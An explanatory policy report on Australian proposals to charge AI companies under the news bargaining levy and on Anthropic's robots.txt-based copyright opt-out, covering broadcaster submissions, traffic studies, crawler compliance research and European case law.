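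The request on privacy is harder to interpret because Australia's Privacy Act exempts journalism by media organisations that publicly commit to privacy standards. If Parliament applied exactly the same rules to AI companies, they might gain an exemption. The ABC presumably wants these companies to accept similar standards and answer for breaches.

The ABC is also an Anthropic customer. In July it announced a deal to use Claude in its newsroom, at first mainly to turn radio programs into written articles (Koskie, 2026, *ABC will trial using AI for journalism*). The stated aim was to free staff for work such as investigations. The deal is consistent with the ABC's submission, since a broadcaster can buy a company's software and still charge for its own archive.

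The ABC has said little publicly about how it would spend money from AI companies, but how it spent money from the platforms gives some idea. In a May submission on how to distribute the levy, the ABC (2026) said its platform deals paid for more than 60 extra regional journalists, up from the 57 positions it reported in 2022. It hoped for similar deals under the new law and saw the levy's distribution fund as a poorer substitute. A contract sets payments for several years, whereas the fund would shrink whenever a platform signed more deals, so the ABC could not safely use it to hire permanent staff.

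The ABC was not on the media regulator's register of news businesses in May. It had never needed to register to reach its deals, and it expected to qualify without difficulty. It would have to be registered before an AI company could count a deal with it towards an offset, unless Parliament wrote a different rule for AI.

### SBS's submission

SBS complained that large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use news without permission, attribution or payment. It said this threatened the news industry's finances and public trust. It also rejected Anthropic's plan to rely on robots.txt.

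Extending the levy would address the complaint about payment but not the question of permission, and a company that paid it could still retell an SBS investigation without naming SBS. Australian copyright law gives authors a right to attribution, but that right belongs to the individual journalist and applies to the use of the work itself, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that repeated only the facts. SBS would need a separate rule or a contract requiring companies to name their sources.

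SBS has a particular interest in a levy as well as a right to negotiate, because Meta never made a deal with it under the 2021 code. In a submission to Treasury, SBS (2025) said the code had not given Meta enough reason to pay fairly for SBS's content, and complained that the government had made no progress on the News Bargaining Incentive since announcing it. An AI company that preferred other publishers could also refuse SBS a deal, but a levy would still require it to pay someone.

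### The cannibalisation argument

The ABC uses "cannibalisation" to describe AI products taking readers from the journalism they depend on. In business, the word usually means that a company's new product takes sales from its old one. For example, someone who wants to know what a flood inquiry found reads a chatbot's answer instead of visiting a news site, and the site loses some advertising revenue or the chance to sell a subscription. If this happens often enough, the outlet employs fewer reporters, nobody covers the next inquiry, and the chatbot eventually has less reporting to draw on.

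Every step in this argument could apply to a commercial newspaper. The ABC, however, carries no advertising and Parliament sets its budget, so losing visits doesn't directly reduce its income. It still loses audience, which matters to an organisation that exists to inform the public. A future government might also cite a smaller audience as a reason to cut its funding, though that would be a political choice and could take years. SBS loses some advertising income when visits fall, but public money cushions the loss.

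The broadcasters' argument therefore fits their commercial competitors better than it fits them. Media companies made much the same argument about social media and search in April, when their *Joint Statement News Bargaining Incentive* (2026) warned that journalism would become unsustainable if platforms didn't pay for the news they profit from. For the ABC, the money would mostly fund extra reporting, as the platform deals did, and would replace little lost income.

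### Do AI answers replace visits?

The best-known evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In March 2025 it recorded the browsing of 900 American adults and analysed nearly 69,000 of their Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

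Google objected that the searches were unrepresentative. A more serious limitation is that Pew didn't assign summaries at random. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not need to visit a website anyway. The summaries probably caused part of the gap, but Pew's figures can't show how much.

Even if AI summaries caused the entire fall in clicks, a typical outlet would lose much less than half its visits. For example, a news site might get 40% of its visits from Google, with summaries appearing on 18% of the relevant searches and the click rate on those searches falling from 15% to 8%, a drop of about 47%. The site would lose 40% × 18% × 47%, or about 3.4%, of its visits. If half of searches showed a summary, it would lose about 9%. The 79% fall that SBS cited in 2025 was for a site ranked first for a particular query, so it doesn't describe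 an outlet's total traffic.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported a bigger overall fall. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat. AI summaries spread during that year, but demand for news was unusually high in November 2024 because of the American presidential election. Changes in how Google ranks news sites may also have contributed.

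These two studies are about Google's search engine, which the levy already covers. The evidence that AI reduces visits is therefore stronger for Google's search engine than for the stand-alone chatbots that the broadcasters want to add to the levy.

Chatbots send few readers to publishers. *The 1,500:1 problem*, an opinion piece in AdNews, reports that click-through rates from AI applications fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. Publishers with AI licensing deals had higher rates, but theirs also fell, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. Google sent 678 visitors for every one from an AI application.

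The numbers appear to come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots and so benefits when publishers worry about those bots. ACMA (2026), Australia's media regulator, warned in a literature review on AI in media that claims from consultancies, advocacy groups and technology businesses may be biased. A low click-through rate also doesn't show how many visits publishers lost, because some people who ask a chatbot about an inquiry would never have looked for an article on it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, only 7% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, though the share was about twice as high among people under 25. Use has probably grown since.

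### Duggan's figure of 24,000 pages

In mid-2026, Tim Duggan, chair of the Digital Publishers Alliance, told the National Press Club that Claude scraped 24,000 pages for every referral it sent back to publishers, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *AI companies urged to pay up or stay out of Australia*.

The 24,000 figure probably comes from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites and publishes a "crawl-to-refer" ratio for AI companies. Cloudflare divides the number of page requests made by a company's crawlers by the number of page visits that come from that company's services. It put Anthropic's ratio at about 286,000 in January 2025 and 38,000 that July, so 24,000 could be a later reading.

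If Cloudflare is the source, the figure covers websites of every kind around the world. It doesn't measure how many pages Anthropic copied from Australian news sites, because a crawler that requests 24,000 pages and sends one visitor has the same ratio as one that requests 24 million and sends a thousand. Cloudflare also counts repeat requests for the same page separately. It misses many visits from mobile and desktop apps because the apps don't identify themselves as the source. The true ratio is therefore probably lower.

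These flaws probably don't explain the whole gap with Google, whose ratio was about five in July 2025. Duggan is right that Anthropic took far more pages than it sent visitors. But this is weak evidence of cannibalisation, since most pages copied for training don't represent a lost visit to the site. It better supports the complaint about fairness, which is that publishers once let search engines copy their pages in return for readers and now get few readers from AI crawlers.

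### Accuracy and Australian sources

SBS's warning about public trust depends on what the AI answers contain. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised the largest test of such answers in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20%.

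The journalists knew which assistant they were assessing, and their employers have an interest in the result. Neither the ABC nor SBS took part. The assistants dated from May and June 2025, and newer models are much more capable, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026. The finding on sourcing supports SBS's request for attribution, because wrongly crediting a claim to a broadcaster can damage its reputation even if the reader never visits its site.

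Errors in AI answers add little to the cannibalisation argument, because people who know the answers are unreliable have more reason to check the original report. The test is more useful for the ABC's request about defamation, since a false statement can harm a person whether a newsroom or a chatbot produced it.

Koskie, the University of Sydney researcher who wrote about the ABC's deal with Anthropic, examined how often Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, sends Australians to local news. He collected 434 news summaries it produced over 31 days in response to seven prompts. Only about a fifth linked to Australian outlets, and more than half of the most-cited sites were American. Three of the seven prompts produced no Australian sources.

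The link count covered only Copilot, for one month, and can't show whether Copilot used Australian reporting without citing it. If Copilot mostly used American sources, Australian outlets would still lose visits, but it would be misleading to call payment compensation for the use of their work. The case for a levy would then depend on what happens to journalism when people stop visiting local outlets.

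### The researchers' case for including AI

Seven researchers from the University of Canberra and RMIT University had already argued for the extension in May, when Treasury asked for comments on the draft law. Park, Howden and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the exposure draft of the News Media Bargaining (Administration) Act*, proposed replacing the law's two fixed categories, social media and search, with "digital news intermediaries". The term comes from Canada's news-payment law and would cover any service that makes journalism available to users, including a chatbot.

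To decide which of these services should pay, they would consider:

- how many people use the service
- how far it directs attention towards news or away from it
- how far it earns money from advertising or from holding users' attention

The broadcasters' best argument is that the law should cover services based on what they do, because people move between them. For instance, someone may switch from Google's AI summaries, which the levy covers, to ChatGPT, which it doesn't. The Law Council of Australia's Competition and Consumer Committee made a similar point about the government's earlier consultation paper, calling the fixed categories unnecessarily rigid. A University of Sydney *Submission to the News Bargaining Incentive* also recommended considering major generative AI platforms.

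Park and colleagues also argued that AI companies were starting to resemble the platforms the law was written for, and noted that OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The advertising point supports charging OpenAI but not Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Under the third criterion, Anthropic might owe little or nothing, even though SBS named Claude in its complaint.

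The researchers' concern about small publishers also applies to AI. As of 12 May, the official register listed 85 news businesses, which ran more than 400 outlets. If each AI company could choose eight of them, all the companies might choose the same eight. The researchers wanted at least ten deals per platform, and an offset of A$3 for each dollar paid to small publishers and those serving neglected communities. The final law moved partway towards this, with a minimum of eight deals and an offset of A$2. A higher offset makes deals with small publishers more attractive but reduces the total a company needs to spend. With an offset of A$3, a company could cancel A$12 million of levy by paying them A$4 million.

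The ABC and SBS also wanted deals to last several years. This would be especially useful with AI companies, because a company could otherwise pay for an archive once, train a model on it and keep benefiting from the model without paying again.

### What an AI company would owe

The levy's threshold is A$250 million of Australian digital advertising revenue, according to the Australian Taxation Office. An AI company that earns mainly from subscriptions and business customers could stay below it even if the levy did not exclude language models.

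Suppose an AI company earns A$500 million a year in Australia, a tenth of it from advertising. At the current rate of 2.75%, it would owe A$13.75 million if the charge applied to all of that revenue, and A$1.375 million if it applied only to advertising revenue.

| Rule | Revenue charged | Levy | Deals that would cancel it, at A$1.50 of offset per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | None | A$0 | None needed |
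| AI exclusion deleted, A$250m advertising threshold kept | None, because A$50m is below the threshold | A$0 | None needed |
| Advertising revenue, with a lower threshold | A$50m | A$1.375m | A$0.92m |
| All Australian revenue | A$500m | A$13.75m | A$9.17m |

On the advertising base, the company would need to share about A$920,000 among at least eight publishers, or an average of A$115,000 each. It would save only A$455,000 compared with paying the levy, and the cost of negotiating eight contracts could use up much of that. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy, so the levy would give the company no reason to pay the ABC more than about A$229,000, which is too little to rebuild a program of 60 regional reporters.

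Charging all revenue would raise the useful maximum for one publisher to about A$2.3 million, but it would also charge the company for business unrelated to news. SBS doesn't lose readers when a bank pays for AI to write software or a hospital uses it to summarise patient notes. The government narrowed the levy in August partly because of worries that it would discourage investment, and a charge on total revenue would revive those worries.

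Levying only consumer revenue is a possible compromise. If the company in the example earned A$150 million from individual subscribers and A$50 million from advertising, with the rest coming from businesses, a levy on subscriptions and advertising would be A$5.5 million. Consumer revenue would still be an imprecise measure of news use, because individual subscribers also use chatbots for recipes and homework. The levy would also be hard to apply to Microsoft or Google, which can sell AI as part of a larger package, so the tax office would need a rule for dividing the price.

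Local and independent publishers also objected to using advertising as the test, arguing in submissions to the 2025 consultation that AI services affect news traffic even when those services earn little from it (Sinha, 2026). This is a good reason to count users when deciding which companies to cover, but Parliament would still need a sum of money to base the charge on.

Another option is to charge for each Australian news page that a chatbot retrieves. At one cent a page, 100 million retrievals would cost A$1 million. This charge would reflect actual use of news much more closely than a share of revenue would. But it would give the company a reason to have the chatbot answer from foreign sites or from the model's training alone, and it would not cover news used to train the model.

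Parliament would also need to decide which contracts count. The current offset covers payments to support news production or to make news available on a platform. If a licence to train on the ABC's radio archive counted, the levy would encourage companies to buy licences from the ABC. If it didn't count, a company that had already paid the ABC for the archive could still owe the full levy.

### Objections to extending the levy

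Copyright law deliberately leaves people free to repeat the facts in news reports, and Parliament would be using a tax to restrict that freedom if it charged AI companies for doing so. This objection is strong if the levy is a price for using facts, but weaker if it is a tax to support reporting, because governments regularly tax one activity to pay for another without claiming that the first uses up the second.

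But if the levy is a tax, supporters have to explain why AI companies should pay for a service that benefits everyone. They could answer that AI companies profit from accurate public information and may be weakening the businesses that supply it. The evidence that they are weakening those businesses is incomplete, especially for stand-alone chatbots. Parliament could instead support reporting from general taxation. *Labor finalises proposed news tax on tech giants* (Patterson and Ahern, 2026) describes a University of Canberra report that examined a refundable tax offset for journalists' salaries. The offset would help an outlet in proportion to what it spent on reporting. It would do little for the ABC, which doesn't pay ordinary income tax, unless the government also adjusted the ABC's budget.

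The UTS Centre for Media Transition (2026) wanted to replace the 2021 code with a simpler levy that had no link to commercial deals. If AI companies paid a levy like this, no one would have to decide which contracts count, and the companies couldn't choose which publishers to support. But the ABC would lose the multi-year contracts it prefers, and companies would lose an incentive to license archives.

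American trade groups would almost certainly also object. According to Sinha, the National Foreign Trade Council told the 2025 consultation that the existing plan was a discriminatory digital tax on American companies. CCIA has called the enacted levy a way to extract money from foreign suppliers and give it to Australian businesses. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic would increase the number of American companies that pay.

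AI companies might also respond by dropping Australian news, as Meta dropped news in Canada. They could do this less visibly than Meta did, by setting their software not to retrieve pages from Australian outlets. Users might notice only that answers about the flood inquiry had become vague or cited an overseas site. Koskie's results suggest that an assistant can already produce most of its news summaries without linking to an Australian source.

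Whether an AI company would gain by no longer retrieving ABC pages depends on the levy's design. Under the current rule, a platform owes the levy whether or not it carries news. If Parliament extended that rule to AI, a company that stopped retrieving the pages would owe just as much and have a worse product. If the levy were charged for each retrieval, the company would owe less.

Offsets could cause a narrower version of the problem. A company with eight deals might retrieve news mainly from those eight publishers, since its contracts would clearly permit it to use their work. A small outlet without a deal could then miss out on payment and lose the few readers that chatbots now send it. Parliament could require AI services to include a range of Australian outlets, but officials would then have to judge which sources belonged in answers about the news, including news about the government.

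## Anthropic's opt-out request and how well robots.txt works, October 2026

The broadcasters asked the committee to make AI companies pay for news, while Anthropic asked for a lawful way to train models in Australia. Anthropic told the committee it accepts that the government has ruled out a text and data mining exception, Stan reported. It instead proposed a "narrow form of conditional approval", under which a company that met certain conditions could train on Australian material, and copyright owners could keep their work out by blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt.

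### What the two companies offered

Anthropic's plan specifies only one condition, respect for robots.txt. The company left the details of help for creators to the government. It was "open to considering" investment or other requirements "designed to support the future of Australian creators", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026).

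The offer commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic could consider a condition and then reject it, and the offer doesn't specify an amount. It also doesn't link payments to use, so the money could go to an arts festival while the journalists whose articles were used to train the model received nothing.

OpenAI asked for "a balanced copyright framework that allows models to learn from publicly available information", with opportunities for copyright owners to collaborate. Almost everything on the ABC's news site is publicly available but still under copyright, so OpenAI's wording is broader than Anthropic's. The passages that The News International quotes include no opt-out or other condition.

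### How conditional approval differs from Europe's exception

The best-known opt-out rule is Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. The person copying doesn't have to apply for permission or invest anything.

The approval Anthropic proposes would presumably cover only companies that met the conditions. A Melbourne start-up with no data centre to offer could use a rule like Europe's, but might not qualify for an approval that depended on investment. A company that ignores an owner's objection under Europe's Article 4 infringes copyright in that owner's work. The government could also withdraw an approval, and the company could then lose its protection for everything it trained on, which would give it a much stronger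 reason to obey. This would depend on how Parliament drafted the Australian rule.

The two rules are nearly the same for an owner who takes no action. A company may train on the work without asking and owes the owner nothing, unless payment is one of the conditions. The legal mechanism is similar too, because an approval can protect a company only if Parliament does what an exception does, and provides that the copying does not infringe copyright or that owners cannot sue over it. In July, Australasian Lawyer expected that none of the reforms then under discussion would copy the European model, and that training in Australia would still require permission. Anthropic's plan would end that requirement for every work whose owner had not objected.

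Critics also object to both rules under the Berne Convention, which does not allow a country to make foreign authors complete formalities before they can enjoy their rights. The critics say having to post a notice on a website is such a formality. Defenders reply that authors who post nothing keep their copyright and lose control over only one kind of use. No international tribunal has decided the question.

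### A robots.txt file for a news site

A Dutch software engineer, Martijn Koster, proposed robots.txt in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a formal protocol in 2022. The file sits at a fixed address on a website, where any crawler can read it before it opens other pages. A news site that wants to refuse training but still appear in Claude's answers could publish this:

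```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /investigations/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each group names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A single slash means the whole site, and the star stands for every crawler that no other group names. A crawler with its own group follows only that group, so the file has to repeat the rule about drafts in the Claude-User group. Without it, Claude-User could open the drafts folder even though the star group closes it to others.

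In its policy for website owners, Anthropic describes three crawlers and what happens when a site blocks them.

| Crawler | Purpose | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Collects pages that may go into training data | Signals that Anthropic should leave the site's future material out of training |
| Claude-SearchBot | Indexes pages to improve Claude's search results | The site may appear less often or less accurately in those results |
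| Claude-User | Opens a page when a user's question calls for it | Claude cannot retrieve the page for an answer, and the site may be less visible |

Blocking ClaudeBot doesn't directly reduce a site's readership. A public broadcaster might still hesitate, because later models would have less information about Australia without its reporting. Blocking the search and user crawlers is a harder choice for a commercial site, because it loses any visits Claude sends it. The ABC and SBS want to reach everyone, so they have a reason to allow them even if few people click through.

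OpenAI also uses separate crawlers, with GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for users' requests. Most websites don't make use of these distinctions. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in their sample had only general rules for all crawlers. Some companies also use one crawler for several purposes, so a site can't refuse training without losing something else. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement protocol, Cloudflare describes a small site's choice as allowing AI training or losing discoverability.

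On 30 October, about a month after its submission became public, Anthropic began to recognise a general "no AI training" signal that follows an IETF draft. Site owners can now object without knowing the name ClaudeBot. But if a site's robots.txt file names ClaudeBot, Anthropic follows that rule instead of the general one. A site that already allows ClaudeBot by name would therefore stay open to it after adding the new signal, until someone edited the old rule. Anthropic is introducing the change gradually and says how it interprets the signal may change as the standard develops.

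### What the file doesn't cover

Unlike copyright, which applies to a work, robots.txt applies to a website. If a regional newspaper republishes an ABC investigation under licence and doesn't block crawlers, a crawler can copy the investigation there, even if the ABC's own file blocks it. Anthropic also asks owners to put a file on every subdomain they want to exclude. A broadcaster that keeps its news, video and radio at separate addresses needs a file for each, and it has no control over the directories that carry its podcasts.

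AI companies can also get pages from collections made by others, such as Common Crawl, a free web archive with its own crawler, CCBot. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined websites in five European countries. Of the sites that objected to AI training by naming crawlers, 18% to 53% also blocked CCBot, depending on the country. Many of the others had blocked ClaudeBot or GPTBot but allowed Common Crawl to copy the same pages for anyone to download. An Australian opt-out rule would have to specify whether an AI company must check if a site currently objects to AI training before using an archived copy.

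Adding a line to robots.txt also doesn't remove copies that were already collected. Anthropic's policy refers to a site's "future materials", so an outlet that blocked ClaudeBot this year may still have twenty years of articles in earlier collections. A law could require companies to remove those articles before training their next model, but that wouldn't change the models they had already trained.

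SBS complained that blocking new training bots puts the burden of monitoring on copyright owners. If a site's robots.txt file blocks crawlers only by name, a crawler with a new name has access until the owner adds it. An owner can avoid this by blocking all crawlers by default and listing the ones allowed, but that also blocks any useful crawler missing from the list, such as a new search engine's.

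Finally, robots.txt has no legal force of its own, but a company that copies the ABC's articles in Australia for training without a licence already infringes copyright, whether or not the file blocks its crawler. Under Anthropic's plan, the lawfulness of the copying would depend on the file, so a company that ignored it could face a claim for damages. That would partly address SBS's complaint about crawlers that ignore robots.txt. But SBS would still have to discover the copying. Its server logs record visits from crawlers that identify themselves accurately, and SBS can't tell from them whether a company took the same article from an archive.

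### Do crawlers obey?

SBS told the committee that "robots.txt mechanisms are routinely ignored or bypassed." Anthropic's policy is for its crawlers to follow the standard directives in robots.txt and not try to get around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Both statements can be true, since SBS was describing crawlers in general.

The most detailed test comes from Duke University in the United States. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed visits to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 crawlers that gave a recognisable name. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. The normal file restricted almost nothing. A stricter version set a 30-second wait between pages, another allowed most crawlers into only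 one folder, and the strictest barred most of them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight search and archive crawlers.

The researchers scored each crawler by the share of its behaviour that followed the rule. The total ban allowed crawlers to open only robots.txt, so one that read the file and then copied four pages scored 20%.

| Crawler | Company | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the permitted folder | Stayed out entirely |
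|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all the crawlers, compliance averaged 62% for the delay, 31% for the folder rule and 26% for the total ban. Those averages support SBS's word "routinely", although they include link-preview tools and general scraping software that may have nothing to do with AI. ClaudeBot's results support Anthropic on the two rules that matter for copyright. Its poor score on the delay matters less, because the delay isn't part of the official protocol and affects only server load.

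The sample for individual crawlers was fairly small. ClaudeBot made only 684 visits to all 36 sites during the 40 days, and a university's websites may not attract the same attention from crawlers as a national broadcaster's. An earlier, even smaller study, which Kim and colleagues summarise, had similar results. Seven AI crawlers visited its test site. The six from companies that had promised to obey robots.txt all did so, while the seventh, from a company that had made no such promise, did not.

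Some violations of robots.txt also come from unknown operators using a well-known crawler's name. The Duke researchers found possible signs of such impersonation for 18 crawlers, including ClaudeBot, though usually in a tiny share of visits. SBS could therefore see a forbidden visit from "ClaudeBot" in its logs and wrongly blame Anthropic.

Delay was a more common problem. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently read robots.txt at least once a week. If an outlet changed its rules, crawlers might still be following the old ones a week later.

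More recent evidence covers retrieval rather than training. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for *Fetch, Read, Reuse* from KAUST, a Saudi university, between September and November 2026. They published pages containing unique codes on two of their own websites, asked AI models about those pages and matched each answer to the visits in the server logs. Claude-User had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it requested. ChatGPT-User and the crawler of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, never requested the file. Both test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic's service would have obeyed a ban. However, a service that never reads the file can follow it only by chance or by getting the rules some other way.

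OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. This argument has some merit, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt when someone opens an article. But a browser doesn't share one person's copy of a page with strangers, and the KAUST researchers found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one person to answer other people's questions, sometimes for a day or more after the original had changed. If the ABC corrected a false accusation, chatbots might still repeat the old version that evening. A fee for each page retrieved would also pay the ABC only once for a copy that served many readers.

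OpenAI seems to have changed its position. The Duke researchers recorded its promise that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt. In their 2025 experiment, however, the crawler obeyed the total ban but mostly ignored the rule confining it to one folder. Publishers who relied on the promise had no say in the change. Anthropic's record is much better than SBS's remark implies, but it also depends on a policy the company can change, and Parliament's rule would apply to every company that wanted to train in Australia.

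### What Europe's courts have accepted as an objection

EU countries had to write Article 4 into their own law by June 2021. For work that is publicly available online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to object, but it doesn't define the term. National laws differ, as Lawenda's comparison of five of them shows. In Germany, an objection to the use of online work counts only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata (descriptive information attached to a file), while Slovakia's text doesn't require any particular form.

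In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that builds collections of images and captions for AI training. LAION had copied one of his pictures from the site of an agency whose terms prohibited automated copying. The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 because it accepted the copying as scientific research. The court did not need to decide whether an objection in ordinary language is machine-readable, but said it might be, presumably because software can now interpret such language.

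A higher court in Hamburg was more cautious in December 2025, calling the question disputed and saying that the law did not require a particular technology. It also treated the agency's objection as the photographer's own, which would help freelancers whose work appears on sites they don't run. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

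European courts have not settled whether a robots.txt file is enough to opt out. In 2024 the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine. In a case that Dutch publishers brought against a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. On that reasoning, an owner who blocks some crawlers by name may not have objected to the others. A Hungarian court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 of the 2019 directive applies to training a language model at all. The Court of Justice had not answered as of October 2026.

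A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to respect these objections. Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable objections. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code gives copyright owners a clearer promise to cite, but under its terms, following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. The European Commission began consulting on a list of accepted ways to object in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026, so companies that want to comply must guess which signals count.

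### Who opts out

In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic for any signal against AI training. Few had one, with shares ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

These figures are probably a little low, because Lawenda took the list of websites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from Slovakia's official register of web addresses, the rate was 4.30% instead of 2.94%.

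Many of the site owners behind these objections may not have chosen to object. Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Owners can remove it, but about 60% of the Czech shops on the platform still had it in October. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. When a hosting company left the setting off by default, no more than 2.1% of its sites used it.

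Lawenda's count can't show how many of the other owners are content with AI training, want to appear in AI answers or have never heard of the rule.

News organisations are more likely to block AI crawlers. By the end of 2023, 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's, according to a Reuters Institute count that Lawenda cites. Lawenda also cites *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025), which found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. The ABC and SBS could therefore opt out without much trouble. Under an opt-out rule, AI companies could use the worst news sites for free but would need to buy access to many of the best, which might help the broadcasters sell licences. People with small websites would fare worse because they are less likely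 to notice the rule or receive a licensing offer.

### Why Britain changed its mind

The British government proposed its own copyright exception with an opt-out in December 2024 as its preferred option. The Copyright Agency (2025) noted in its response to the Productivity Commission that the government no longer had a preferred option by September 2025, and the government confirmed this in March 2026.

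Political opposition was the main reason. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent, led several votes in 2025 to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded to the government's consultation, and only about 3% of those who answered its online survey supported the preferred option. The respondents chose to take part and many worked in creative industries, so they do not represent the public, though they include people who would have had to use the opt-out.

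The British government had also said that its exception would depend on simple tools for objecting and on enough disclosure for copyright owners to check that companies complied, but neither existed in a form that owners trusted. Britain's retreat is evidence about politics and missing tools. Because the rule was never tried, it doesn't show how well an opt-out works.

Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, warned Australia in September not to adopt a similar plan (Stan, 2026, *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*).

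### Which problems have a technical answer

Several of SBS's objections are about weaknesses in the tools, and engineers are already working on fixes for some of these. A general signal against training, like the one Anthropic now recognises, would spare owners from tracking the names of new crawlers if the law made every company follow it. Digital signatures can prove which company sent a crawler, which would make impostors easier to find, and Cloudflare already offers a system for this. The law could also make crawlers reread robots.txt every 24 hours, which is Google's standard interval.

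An opt-out is harder to apply to reposted articles. Australia could create a public register of works whose owners object, and require AI companies to check their training data against it. Software can quickly find exact copies of registered articles, but it would miss some edited versions and produce some false matches. Someone would also have to pay for the register and settle disputes. Even so, the register would shift much of the work of finding reposted copies from owners to AI companies.

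None of this answers SBS's main point, that "the onus should be on AI companies to avoid wrongdoing". Anthropic's best reply is that an owner can add two lines to a file in minutes, whereas a company would have to find and contact the owners of millions of sites, many of them anonymous. Asking owners to opt out makes sense if the aim is to reach a decision on each site with the least effort. But people who want to use someone else's property usually have to ask, even when asking is inconvenient. Under an opt-out rule, the company benefits from the training, while the owner has to do the work of refusing and receives nothing for it.

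Shoptet's setting shows that website platforms could change the outcome without any new law. If the companies that host most small websites all refused training by default, an opt-out rule would work almost like a permission-first rule, and Anthropic would gain little from it. AI companies could then argue that a platform's setting isn't the owner's decision, which European law hasn't settled. Parliament would have to say whether such a setting counts, and that would determine whether most owners who do nothing are treated as having refused or agreed.

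## The hearing of 6 October and the dispute since

The ABC, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evidence to the joint committee on 6 October 2026, a few days after their submissions became public. The ABC said AI companies could already license what they needed, while Anthropic said nobody could license everything. Both could be right, because a company may not need everything.

### The ABC's evidence

Kate Gilchrist, the ABC's head of content and legal operations, called the copyright system "completely adequate to manage the business of AI", Reuters reported. She opposed an opt-out rule because the ABC could not "scour the internet" to object on every site that carries its material.

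Her objection is about copies on sites the ABC doesn't run. The ABC puts programs on YouTube, for example, and only Google can change the robots.txt file there.

Gilchrist also told the committee that the ABC had no "conclusive evidence" of scraping, though she thought it likely. The ABC could look for some evidence itself by searching the web archive Common Crawl's public index of the pages it has copied. But finding ABC pages there wouldn't prove that a particular company had trained on them, or had done so in Australia. The Federal Court can order a company to hand over documents before a case begins if a copyright owner reasonably believes it may have a claim but can't yet decide whether to sue. The owner would have to pay for the application and might lose it.

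The Copyright Act gives the ABC a clear right to refuse, but that right is less useful if the ABC can't find out when someone has infringed it, so the description "completely adequate" is hard to accept in full. Compulsory disclosure of training material, which SBS has requested, would do more to help the ABC detect infringement than leaving the law unchanged.

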